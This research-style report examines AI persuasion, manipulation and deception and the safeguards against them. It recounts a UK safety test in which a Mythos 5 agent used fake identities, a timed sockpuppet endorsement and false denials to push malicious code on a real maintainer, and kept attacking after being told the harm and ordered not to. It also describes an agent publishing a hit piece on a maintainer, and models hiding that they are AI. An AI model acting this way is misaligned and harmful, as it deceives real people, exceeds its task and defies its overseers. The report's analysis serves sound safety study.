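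In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that accounts run by GPT-4o changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of the forum's human users. The accounts lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

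Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, calls the experiment unethical but thinks this made it more realistic, since real manipulators don't ask for consent either. In an OpenAI test, contractors read arguments that GPT-4o had written in the style of the same forum and ranked them at only about the 78th percentile of human arguments. The invented life stories may explain part of the difference. The method may also explain part of it, because the contractors judged how persuasive the arguments seemed, which Chen and colleagues point out is a poor guide to whether a message changes minds.

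The 98 percent figure is hard to interpret because it ranks the model against ordinary users, many of whom wrote a quick comment and left. A fair comparison would randomly assign a human or an AI reply to each post. People on this forum have also asked for counterarguments, so the model didn't have to get their attention first. The experiment does show that a model with a false identity can win arguments in public without its readers knowing it is an AI.

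There is also some evidence that covert persuasion is weak, such as the small effect in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues. Saying that covert persuasion is hard to detect isn't a full reply to Tadepalli, because someone could use the same point to dismiss any lack of evidence.

### People who are already listening

The lack of visible effects may also reflect how new the technology is, since campaigns have had little time to learn how to use the latest models. Linch gives more weight to the scarcity of real-world effects than to the experiments, and judges today's AI to be somewhere between an ordinary person and an average professional at persuasion. But in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders. Evidence from today's elections can't confirm or refute that forecast.

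Getting attention is hard mainly for outsiders, such as campaigns and foreign governments, who have to interrupt people. It is much easier for a company whose chatbot people open by choice. A third of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and most of those had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. Tadepalli deliberately excludes cases like an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, so the argument is compatible with the evidence from companion apps. A campaign's chatbot may get a reply from 1.7 percent of voters, but a company that wants people to spend two more minutes on its companion app can reach them while they are already using it.

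## Reported incidents of AI deceiving people

Scammers don't take part in experiments, and the study of Claude's chat logs excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent. Most public knowledge of how people use AI to deceive others comes from the companies whose models they used. A company can read what a user typed before it closed the account, but it seldom learns what happened to the victim.

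### People who used a model against others

In August 2025, Anthropic published a threat report about accounts it had banned. Some belonged to North Korean operatives who had used Claude to get remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities. Claude helped them invent careers, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. North Korea used to spend years training people for these jobs, but according to Anthropic, some of the operatives it found could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude.

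In June 2025, the US Department of Justice said that North Korean workers had used stolen or fake identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies. This kind of fraud predates chatbots. The figure doesn't separate the workers who relied on AI from those who didn't, so it doesn't show how many jobs they got because of AI.

In another case from the same report, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Claude helped decide which data to take, used the victims' finances to estimate how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes designed to frighten each victim. Some demands exceeded $500,000. This resembles the blackmail in Anthropic's staged tests, except that here a person chose to commit the crime.

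Anthropic also described a Telegram bot that helped people write romantic messages, apparently for scams. It had more than 10,000 users a month and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", meaning the emotionally intelligent one. Claude supplied warm, fluent prose in languages the senders might not speak well. The number of users shows demand for this, but it doesn't measure how much money anyone lost.

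The best-documented influence campaign that Anthropic has reported, in April 2025, was run by a commercial service that promoted its clients' political views through more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote in each persona's voice and decided when it should comment, like or share. The operators told the personas to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral, and nobody measured whether any reader's opinion changed. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which covert arguments had little effect, suggests that few readers changed their minds.

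These cases show that people already use models against victims, and that the models supply skills those people lack. They are weak evidence of how common this is. A company reports only the users it catches, chooses which cases to publish, and has an interest in looking vigilant. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company has a record of it to report. Measuring how much the AI helped would also require knowing how well the same criminals would have done without it.

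### The UK test in July 2026

AISI, the British government institute whose persuasion research appears earlier, has documented a case in which, unlike in those above, nobody wanted the deception. It measures how well models can hack by having them look for a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran seven models on two such networks, 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, OpenAI has indicated that those two did not involve deceiving people.

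The most serious episode lasted 34.5 hours. After failing to solve the challenge by permitted means, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for software that the simulated network might use. It chose an open-source project unrelated to the test, whose code anyone could read and propose changes to. The agent proposed a change that contained malicious code, then tried to get it approved by the maintainer, the developer who decides which changes to accept.

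The agent researched the project's maintainers and wrote to them under invented identities. It switched to Danish for one who spoke the language, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. When an outsider examined the code and warned publicly that it was malware, the agent denied it. The agent then used a second account to claim to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second for the independent check. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its denial, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

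XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model also called the problems in its code an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct them while trying to put the malicious part back. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

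Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21 percent. These nine runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one agent's long effort, so 21 percent is a poor estimate of how often a fresh run would include such actions.

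### How much the test invited it

AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The instructions didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, since AISI had assumed that the models' safety training made such instructions unnecessary.

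Some tasks were also faulty. The instructions for certain runs mistakenly prohibited access to the part of the network needed for the intended solution, so the agent had no permitted way to succeed. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faults can't be the whole explanation.

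AISI attributes the deception to persistence. The agent had a difficult goal and kept trying different ways to reach it, some of which involved deceiving people. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of an AI going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the agents' behaviour itself more seriously. Similar incidents have occurred with several companies' models, although those companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent them.

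Mitchell's point limits what the incident can show about other kinds of agent. Tricking people is an ordinary part of hacking, so deceiving someone is a smaller departure from orders to break into a network than from orders to book a venue. However, the agent's orders covered only the simulated network. It chose to target a stranger and to use deception without being prompted to do either.

The attempt also failed. In the experiments described earlier, models persuaded people better than champion debaters did, but those people had little reason to be suspicious and nobody to warn them. This maintainer was deciding whether to accept code from a stranger, and an outsider had tested the code in a secure environment and publicly warned about it. AISI doesn't find the failure very reassuring. It says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

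### Whether the agent knew the people were real

In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. The agent had called the people it targeted "personas". If it thought they were characters in the exercise, then from its perspective lying to them was more like bluffing in a card game than committing fraud, though the maintainer would have received the same messages.

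In a follow-up AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by rerunning the episode with different information. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some runs they let the agent continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and in others they only asked it about the situation.

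With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when left to continue the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm.

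The study also collected bad arguments that Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Another was that a real exercise would never send anyone to attack a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that the exercise called for the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reaches whatever conclusion would let it finish the task.

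Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. But the maintainer was real, so we would expect even a merely careless model's invalid arguments to favour that conclusion. A better test would add a case in which the person is simulated and the model can finish its task only by believing they are real. It is more persuasive that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models and persisted after being told the truth.

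The researchers acknowledge that the simulated internet in the reruns is another complication, because a model that suspected it was simulated was right. In one rerun, Mythos 5 wrote that it was on "public GitHub, careful — but this is presumably staged", referring to the website that hosted the project. In the original incident that presumption would have been false, and the agent doesn't seem to have tried very hard to check it.

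### Other models in the same position

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges that gave them a similar opportunity to misbehave. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
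| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These figures measure attacks, and an agent can attack without manipulating anyone. The study also reports deception separately for Opus 4.8, which created a fake identity in 27 percent of runs and influenced a simulated human reviewer in 6 percent. The model might have gone further in longer runs, because it often ran out of room for reasoning before the test ended.

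Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, and the two organisations that studied the incident disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it keeps to its developers' intentions and limits) in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. GPT-6 Astra's results are also difficult to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

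Anthropic called its model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic and AISI published their reviews on the same day in October after sharing transcripts and findings. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for a review independent of both Anthropic and AISI.

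### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, five months before the UK incident, another agent wrote a blog post attacking a software maintainer, this time in ordinary use. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Willison recounts that Shambaugh closed the proposal, which was clearly the work of an AI. The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to the blog post.

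The post was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh believes that the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. If so, this is closer to the pressure account of manipulation than to trickery, although he says that the post also contained invented facts. The attempt failed, and Shambaugh, who already knew that the author was an AI agent, began writing a public reply the same day.

It is unclear how much a person directed the attack. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public records. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the agent's owner could have sent it a message at any point.

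The owner later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The owner said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about it, and that they usually answered its questions with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After people complained, the owner told the agent to "act more professional", but left it running for six days after the post appeared.

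The owner also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI bully or intimidate it, and not to "be an asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the owner claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

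On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post on its own, a 20 percent chance that its owner ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human posed as an AI. The speed of the research and writing, and the agent's later apology, support the first possibility. But nobody can verify what the anonymous owner says, and the owner has an obvious reason to play down any involvement. Shambaugh's estimates are careful, but they are one person's judgement, and he was the target of the post.

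Even if the attack was the agent's own idea, somebody had given the agent a public blog, left it to answer its critics unsupervised, and probably written at least part of a file that encouraged it to fight back. The case therefore falls between instructed and unprompted manipulation. Shambaugh thinks this distinction matters less than people suppose, because if an agent can start harassing people by accident, it would be easy to make one do so on purpose.

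### Learned patterns or planning

Both agents used methods that people have long used. People have posted fake reviews to vouch for products for as long as online reviews have existed. In 2024, programmers discovered a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The person who planted it had gained control of the project after several accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to hand it over. People wrote about the affair at length, and a model released in 2026 was very likely trained on some of that writing. Angry blog posts about being turned away by gatekeepers are also common.

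Neither agent was reciting memorized text, though. In the UK test, the agent changed its tactics as its circumstances changed. It began with friendly persuasion, denied the accusation when someone caught it, and timed a false witness's endorsement to follow the denial. The endorsement referred to the specific code and accusation. Carroll and colleagues suggested treating this sort of adaptation as a sign of intent.

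But many stories about people who get caught also go from denial to excuse to false witness, so the model could have learned the sequence as a whole. Rigby and colleagues would predict roughly this, since they think models absorb the structure of stories. A learned pattern can also be part of a plan, as when a chess player uses a memorised opening to win a game.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested an explanation that relies more on post-training than on human writing. As The Decoder describes it, models develop separate habits for separate kinds of task. A hacking challenge resembles the training exercises that rewarded only success, so the model pursues success without the caution it learned in other settings. This would explain why Mythos 5 could describe an attack as harmful and then carry it out. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect something similar but don't have the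 details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm it.

The results also contain some evidence of planning. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5 and several other models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. An agent that gives up because a method won't work seems to be choosing the method for its results.

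Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

- They could tell the agent that the target network doesn't use the maintainer's software. An agent following a plan should lose interest in the maintainer, while one acting out a familiar script might carry on.
- They could keep the incentive to deceive but move it to a task that looks nothing like hacking, such as persuading a hotel to release a room. If the deception disappeared, that would support Schulman's explanation. All 100 of the AISI scenarios involved hacking, so they can't test this.
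- They could remove accounts of such tricks from the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI, and see whether the agent still invents a false reviewer.

The agent's written reasoning is useful but not conclusive evidence, because an agent could follow a plan that it never writes down. AISI found that models that cheated in hacking tests often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and didn't reliably admit it when asked. The sentence about timing the endorsement is unusually direct evidence because the agent stated both what it would do and what the maintainer was supposed to believe as a result.

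The February agent's public posts survive, but no outsider has seen its reasoning or the private messages that came before the attack. Its owner switched between models from several companies, so no single company has the full record.

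## Technical safeguards and how well they have worked

In the UK test, a suspicious outsider and a careful maintainer kept the agent's malicious code out of the project. Researchers have been looking for protections that depend less on human alertness. One is to train a model on reasons and stories, as Anthropic did to reduce blackmail. Others restrict what a model may claim, tell users they are talking to an AI, scan conversations for manipulation, change which behaviors training rewards, or prepare people in advance.

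### A rule to tell the truth

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a very simple safeguard, an instruction to be accurate. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. One participant named the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. A model then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false.

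In most of the experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how many points belief moved and how many of the claims the model made when promoting a theory were false.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
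| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the truth rule, these models raised belief about as readily as they lowered it, but very large decreases were more common than very large increases. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour.

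OpenAI's ordinary safeguards for GPT-4o made almost no difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations, the same rate as a version whose safeguards the research organisation FAR.AI had removed through training.

The truth rule cut the harmful effect by roughly two thirds and didn't clearly weaken the helpful one. Part of the reduction came from the conversations, about 15 percent, in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64 percent of its usual effect.

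This result is compatible with the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which telling models to use facts made them less accurate, because the instruction there was to give a lot of evidence, while the instruction here was to give true evidence.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the comparison is between separate experiments, and the researchers did not register the third in advance. They also changed two things at once, adding the truth rule and withdrawing the permission to invent evidence. The rule might help less with a model that never had that permission.

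GPT-5.2 resisted without such a rule. When the researchers told it to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The model argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations, refused in 15.6 percent and complied in 21.4 percent. So a developer can build this resistance into a capable model. The other three companies apparently hadn't, since their models complied 88 to 97 percent of the time.

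Corrections also worked. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversations. But the correcting model had the full transcript and the misleading model's instructions, and it responded within minutes. People misled by a chatbot at home are unlikely to get a correction that fast or well informed.

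People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the share willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for one raised that share by at most about 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

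### What a truth rule leaves out

A model can mislead people with true statements, which is known as paltering. For example, it could tell someone who doubts the moon landings that NASA lost the original Apollo 11 video tapes, without mentioning that recordings of the broadcast survive. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations under the truth rule, belief in the theories rose by about 5 points.

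A rule against false claims can also fail to prevent emotional pressure, since "please don't go yet" makes no factual claim. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, such a rule would not have forbidden the model's threat to reveal an affair, because the affair was real within the story.

The experiments by Costello and colleagues concern instructed manipulation, where the rule is weak because whoever gives the instructions can leave it out. It protects people only if the developer trains it into the model or enforces it above the operator's instructions. There is less reason to expect the rule to stop the other two routes. When El and Zou trained models to win customers and votes, most kinds of falsehood increased even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In the reruns of the UK incident, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite a written order not to, so an agent might also ignore an order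 not to deceive.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) included one such "uncensored" model in its tests, a version of Mixtral fine-tuned to answer any question. FAR.AI's version of GPT-4o shows that keeping a model on a company's own servers is not a complete defence. If GPT-5.2 refuses a request, the user can also take it to a model that complies.

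### Labels and stated intentions

Many proposed rules would require labels on AI-written text. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message from GPT-4o supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

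The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. Adding the AI label changed this by about 0.1 points compared with no label, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1.7 to 2.0, so a large reduction is unlikely. Of the readers who saw the label, 94.6 percent believed it, so the result can't be explained by readers missing the label.

However, the study's design made the label unlikely to work. The label described the model as an expert, which is almost a recommendation, and the researchers had already corrected any factual errors in the messages, so it was sensible for readers to ignore the label and consider the arguments.

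Other studies of labels have produced mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they carried an AI label, and another in which disclosure made little difference to the effect of messages matched to the reader's personality. People can be influenced by an argument they judge unpersuasive, which may explain some of the disagreement. In conversation, it also seems to matter little whether people believe they are talking to an AI. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which a model reduced belief in conspiracies whether or not people thought they were talking to a human.

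Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do appears to work better than telling them only that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two disclosure cards shown before a conversation about a policy. One identified the chatbot as an AI, and the other added that it was there to persuade and described how. Only the second card made the chatbot less persuasive, regardless of people's initial views on the policy. People who saw it were more aware afterwards of the attempt to persuade them. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no card (3.4 against 3.0). However, everyone had to complete two rounds of conversation, so the experiment can't show how many people would have avoided the chatbot altogether.

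Disclosure labels like those in online shops may be too weak to alert people when an AI is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book using search results or an AI, and in some conditions the AI steered them towards sponsored titles. Labels modelled on those shops already use did not make the steering apparent enough. The researchers later explained the manipulation in full and offered participants cash instead of the book. This reduced the share who kept the book by only about 5 percentage points. Perhaps most of them liked the book, in which case the steering did them little harm, or perhaps people defend a choice once they have made it.

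Disclosure of intent could help when a law-abiding business instructs an AI system to manipulate people (the next section covers legal duties to disclose), but a fraudster won't disclose it. Disclosure also doesn't address manipulation that nobody intended. If a chatbot learned to flatter users during training, its operator may sincerely tell them that it is there to help.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

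A business can leave out the on-screen label that identifies a chatbot as an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for building disclosure into the model, so that it tells people it is an AI when they ask.

AISI's *RealityTest* (2026) checked whether models do this. AISI first asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31 percent of their responses were direct questions. The rest included questions such as "Are you married?" and proposals for a video call. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might take offence.

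The researchers then put the direct questions to models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The 17 text models admitted to being AI between 8 and 92 percent of the time, and the six speech models between 10 and 57 percent. GPT-4o did so in 13 percent of replies and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86 percent. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model, so someone who gets an evasive answer might do better to rephrase the question. Models were also less forthcoming in scenarios that resembled scams than in customer service, although the instructions for both didn't mention disclosure.

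Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" defeated the safeguard, cutting disclosure to between 3 and 27 percent among the models that had done best. Claude Opus 4.6 had disclosed that it was AI nearly 90 percent of the time when it had no role to play, but the added sentence reduced that rate to below 5 percent. Evasive answers counted as failures, so these figures don't show how often a model claimed outright to be human.

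A professional role can have a similar effect without any such order. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models almost always revealed that they were AI when they had no professional role, but did so in only 36 percent of replies when they had one. The rate was 60 percent for a financial adviser and 24 percent for a neurosurgeon. The researchers didn't ask the models directly whether they were AI, so this is a more demanding test than AISI's.

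Models may also hide that they are AI because it helps with a task. Wynne tested eight leading models in *Is This a Bot?*. All eight concealed their identity when an operator told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without being told to, in tasks designed to reward that deception.

Whether models disclose that they are AI matters more in fraud than in persuasion, where an AI label by itself seems to have little effect. Someone can judge an argument about student athletes without knowing who wrote it, but a woman who learns that the man she has been texting is software also learns that the relationship is false.

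### Detecting manipulation

Software that scans conversations can, in principle, detect manipulation from any of the three routes, because detection doesn't depend on why a model wrote something. Wilczyński and colleagues propose such a classifier, which they call a "Manipulation Fuse".

How well an automated judge performs depends heavily on what it has to decide. RealityTest's judge only had to recognise whether a model had admitted to being an AI, denied it or dodged the question. It scored 0.895 against human labels on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Costello and colleagues' judge had to decide whether a model had tried to persuade someone. It scored 0.66 and agreed with people 84 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Manipulation is even harder to identify, and the Google DeepMind judge described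 earlier was unreliable on borderline cases.

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, close to the rate Sharma and colleagues found for severe cases involving false beliefs. Suppose also that a detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 49,950 others, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about half of them correct. A company could send flagged conversations to human reviewers, but cutting them all off automatically would annoy many people.

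Costello and colleagues warn that fact-checkers and deception monitors may struggle to catch paltering, which is misleading people with true claims. Filters can also miss messages that build trust. Three content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. Companies also can't scan what someone writes with a downloaded model.

Another risk of using a detector during training is that penalising only the manipulation it catches can lead the model to use other kinds instead. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they filtered their model's training conversations. The model stopped lying about bookings but kept using subtler tactics.

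### Rewarding later judgement

A more direct remedy for reward-driven manipulation is to change the reward. Gausen argues in the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that training on short-term preferences may be selecting for the wrong features. Developers could instead ask people to rate advice after seeing how it turned out. Sharma and colleagues found low ratings among users who regretted following Claude's advice, which suggests that these later ratings would add information.

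In the example of the chatbot that sells kettles, much might depend on what customers find out. With instant ratings, its false reply about the last kettle scored one point more than an honest one, and at β = 0.2 the false reply's share of replies rose from 1 percent to about 60 percent. Suppose the shop instead asks for ratings a week later. Customers who have noticed the same kettle still on sale score the false reply one point below an honest one, and everyone else scores it one point above.

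If 30 percent of customers notice, the reply is still 0.4 points ahead on average, and its share rises to about 7 percent. If 70 percent notice, it is 0.4 points behind, and its share falls to about 0.14 percent. It breaks even when half notice. So delayed ratings would work well against lies that most people eventually discover, but could still reward lies that most people don't discover.

Someone convinced of a false belief may even be grateful for it. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted their conspiracy theory than when it debunked it. In the pooled analysis of all four experiments, debunking received the higher ratings, so newer models may differ. Waiting would not by itself correct a high rating from someone who was misled.

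Delaying the rating also gives a model more opportunity to influence the person who will give it, the problem Kasirzadeh and Evans identified in recommender systems. A companion app rewarded for a user's satisfaction after three months might learn to make the user dependent. Rewarding outcomes that can be checked without relying on the user's opinion, such as whether a flight was booked, might be safer, but there is no such check on whether a friendship was good for someone. Changing the reward also wouldn't stop a user from instructing a model to manipulate people, and it might not remove tactics the model learned by imitation.

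### Warning and training users

General warnings seem to have little effect. Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that the information might be inaccurate, but belief in the conspiracy theories still increased. The card describing a chatbot's persuasive purpose was more specific, and people read it just before the conversation it applied to.

Wilczyński and colleagues tested how well people resist misleading AI hints, using a quiz modelled on "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?". Players could ask an AI for hints and knew that some would be misleading. They followed 33 percent of the misleading ones. Some of those players would have chosen the same wrong answer anyway, but players who had already picked the right answer before seeing a misleading hint switched to the wrong one about 17 percent of the time.

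The researchers recommend teaching people about AI, but their results give this only weak support. Visitors to a machine-learning conference were no better at spotting misleading hints than the mostly school-age visitors to a mathematics event, and age and education made no detectable difference either. The conference group played only 48 games, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. Experience with the hints did matter, as players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were worse at detecting false ones.

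Across the conspiracy experiments, people were easier to persuade if they trusted AI more and harder to persuade if they used it often. Practice may make people more careful, though frequent users could also differ in other ways. Trust made people more responsive both when the model promoted a false belief and when it corrected one. Teaching people to distrust chatbots in general could therefore protect them from some falsehoods but make their other false beliefs harder to correct.

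Warnings can help against all three routes because they don't depend on how the model behaves, but they have to reach the person who might be manipulated. If a user asks a chatbot for a letter to a widow, a notice in the chat window reaches the user but not the widow, who sees only the letter.

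## Company rules and laws against AI manipulation

A business that profits from manipulation has little reason to adopt these safeguards voluntarily. Whether it must adopt them depends on the law and on the rules of the company that built the model.

### Google DeepMind's capability threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its rules on what a model can do. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company introduced this level in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory.

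The company starts to act earlier, when test results reach an alert threshold. Staff, with outside experts as needed, then assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response. They may add safeguards, or change the alert threshold if they decide the model is still far from dangerous. The company can release a model that has reached the critical level only after staff write a safety case (an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and an internal governance body approves it.

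That body may consider whether a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release would add little risk. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the safety standard for the rest.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one such assessment. The company ran a smaller study, with 610 UK participants and the same basic design as the one described earlier. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold. It didn't state in the report's text what result would have triggered an alert, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold the model was.

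Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when it was told only to help the user decide. This had little effect on the outcome, because the threshold concerns misuse and the company judges mainly by how well the manipulation works.

Independent testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and few of the replies were overtly harmful. This test measured what the model would write, not whether its replies would change anyone's mind. King says the company has released the materials for its human studies, so outsiders could now repeat those too.

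A separate part of the framework, on misalignment, covers models that manipulate people without being asked. Outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at avoiding detection and at working out its own situation.

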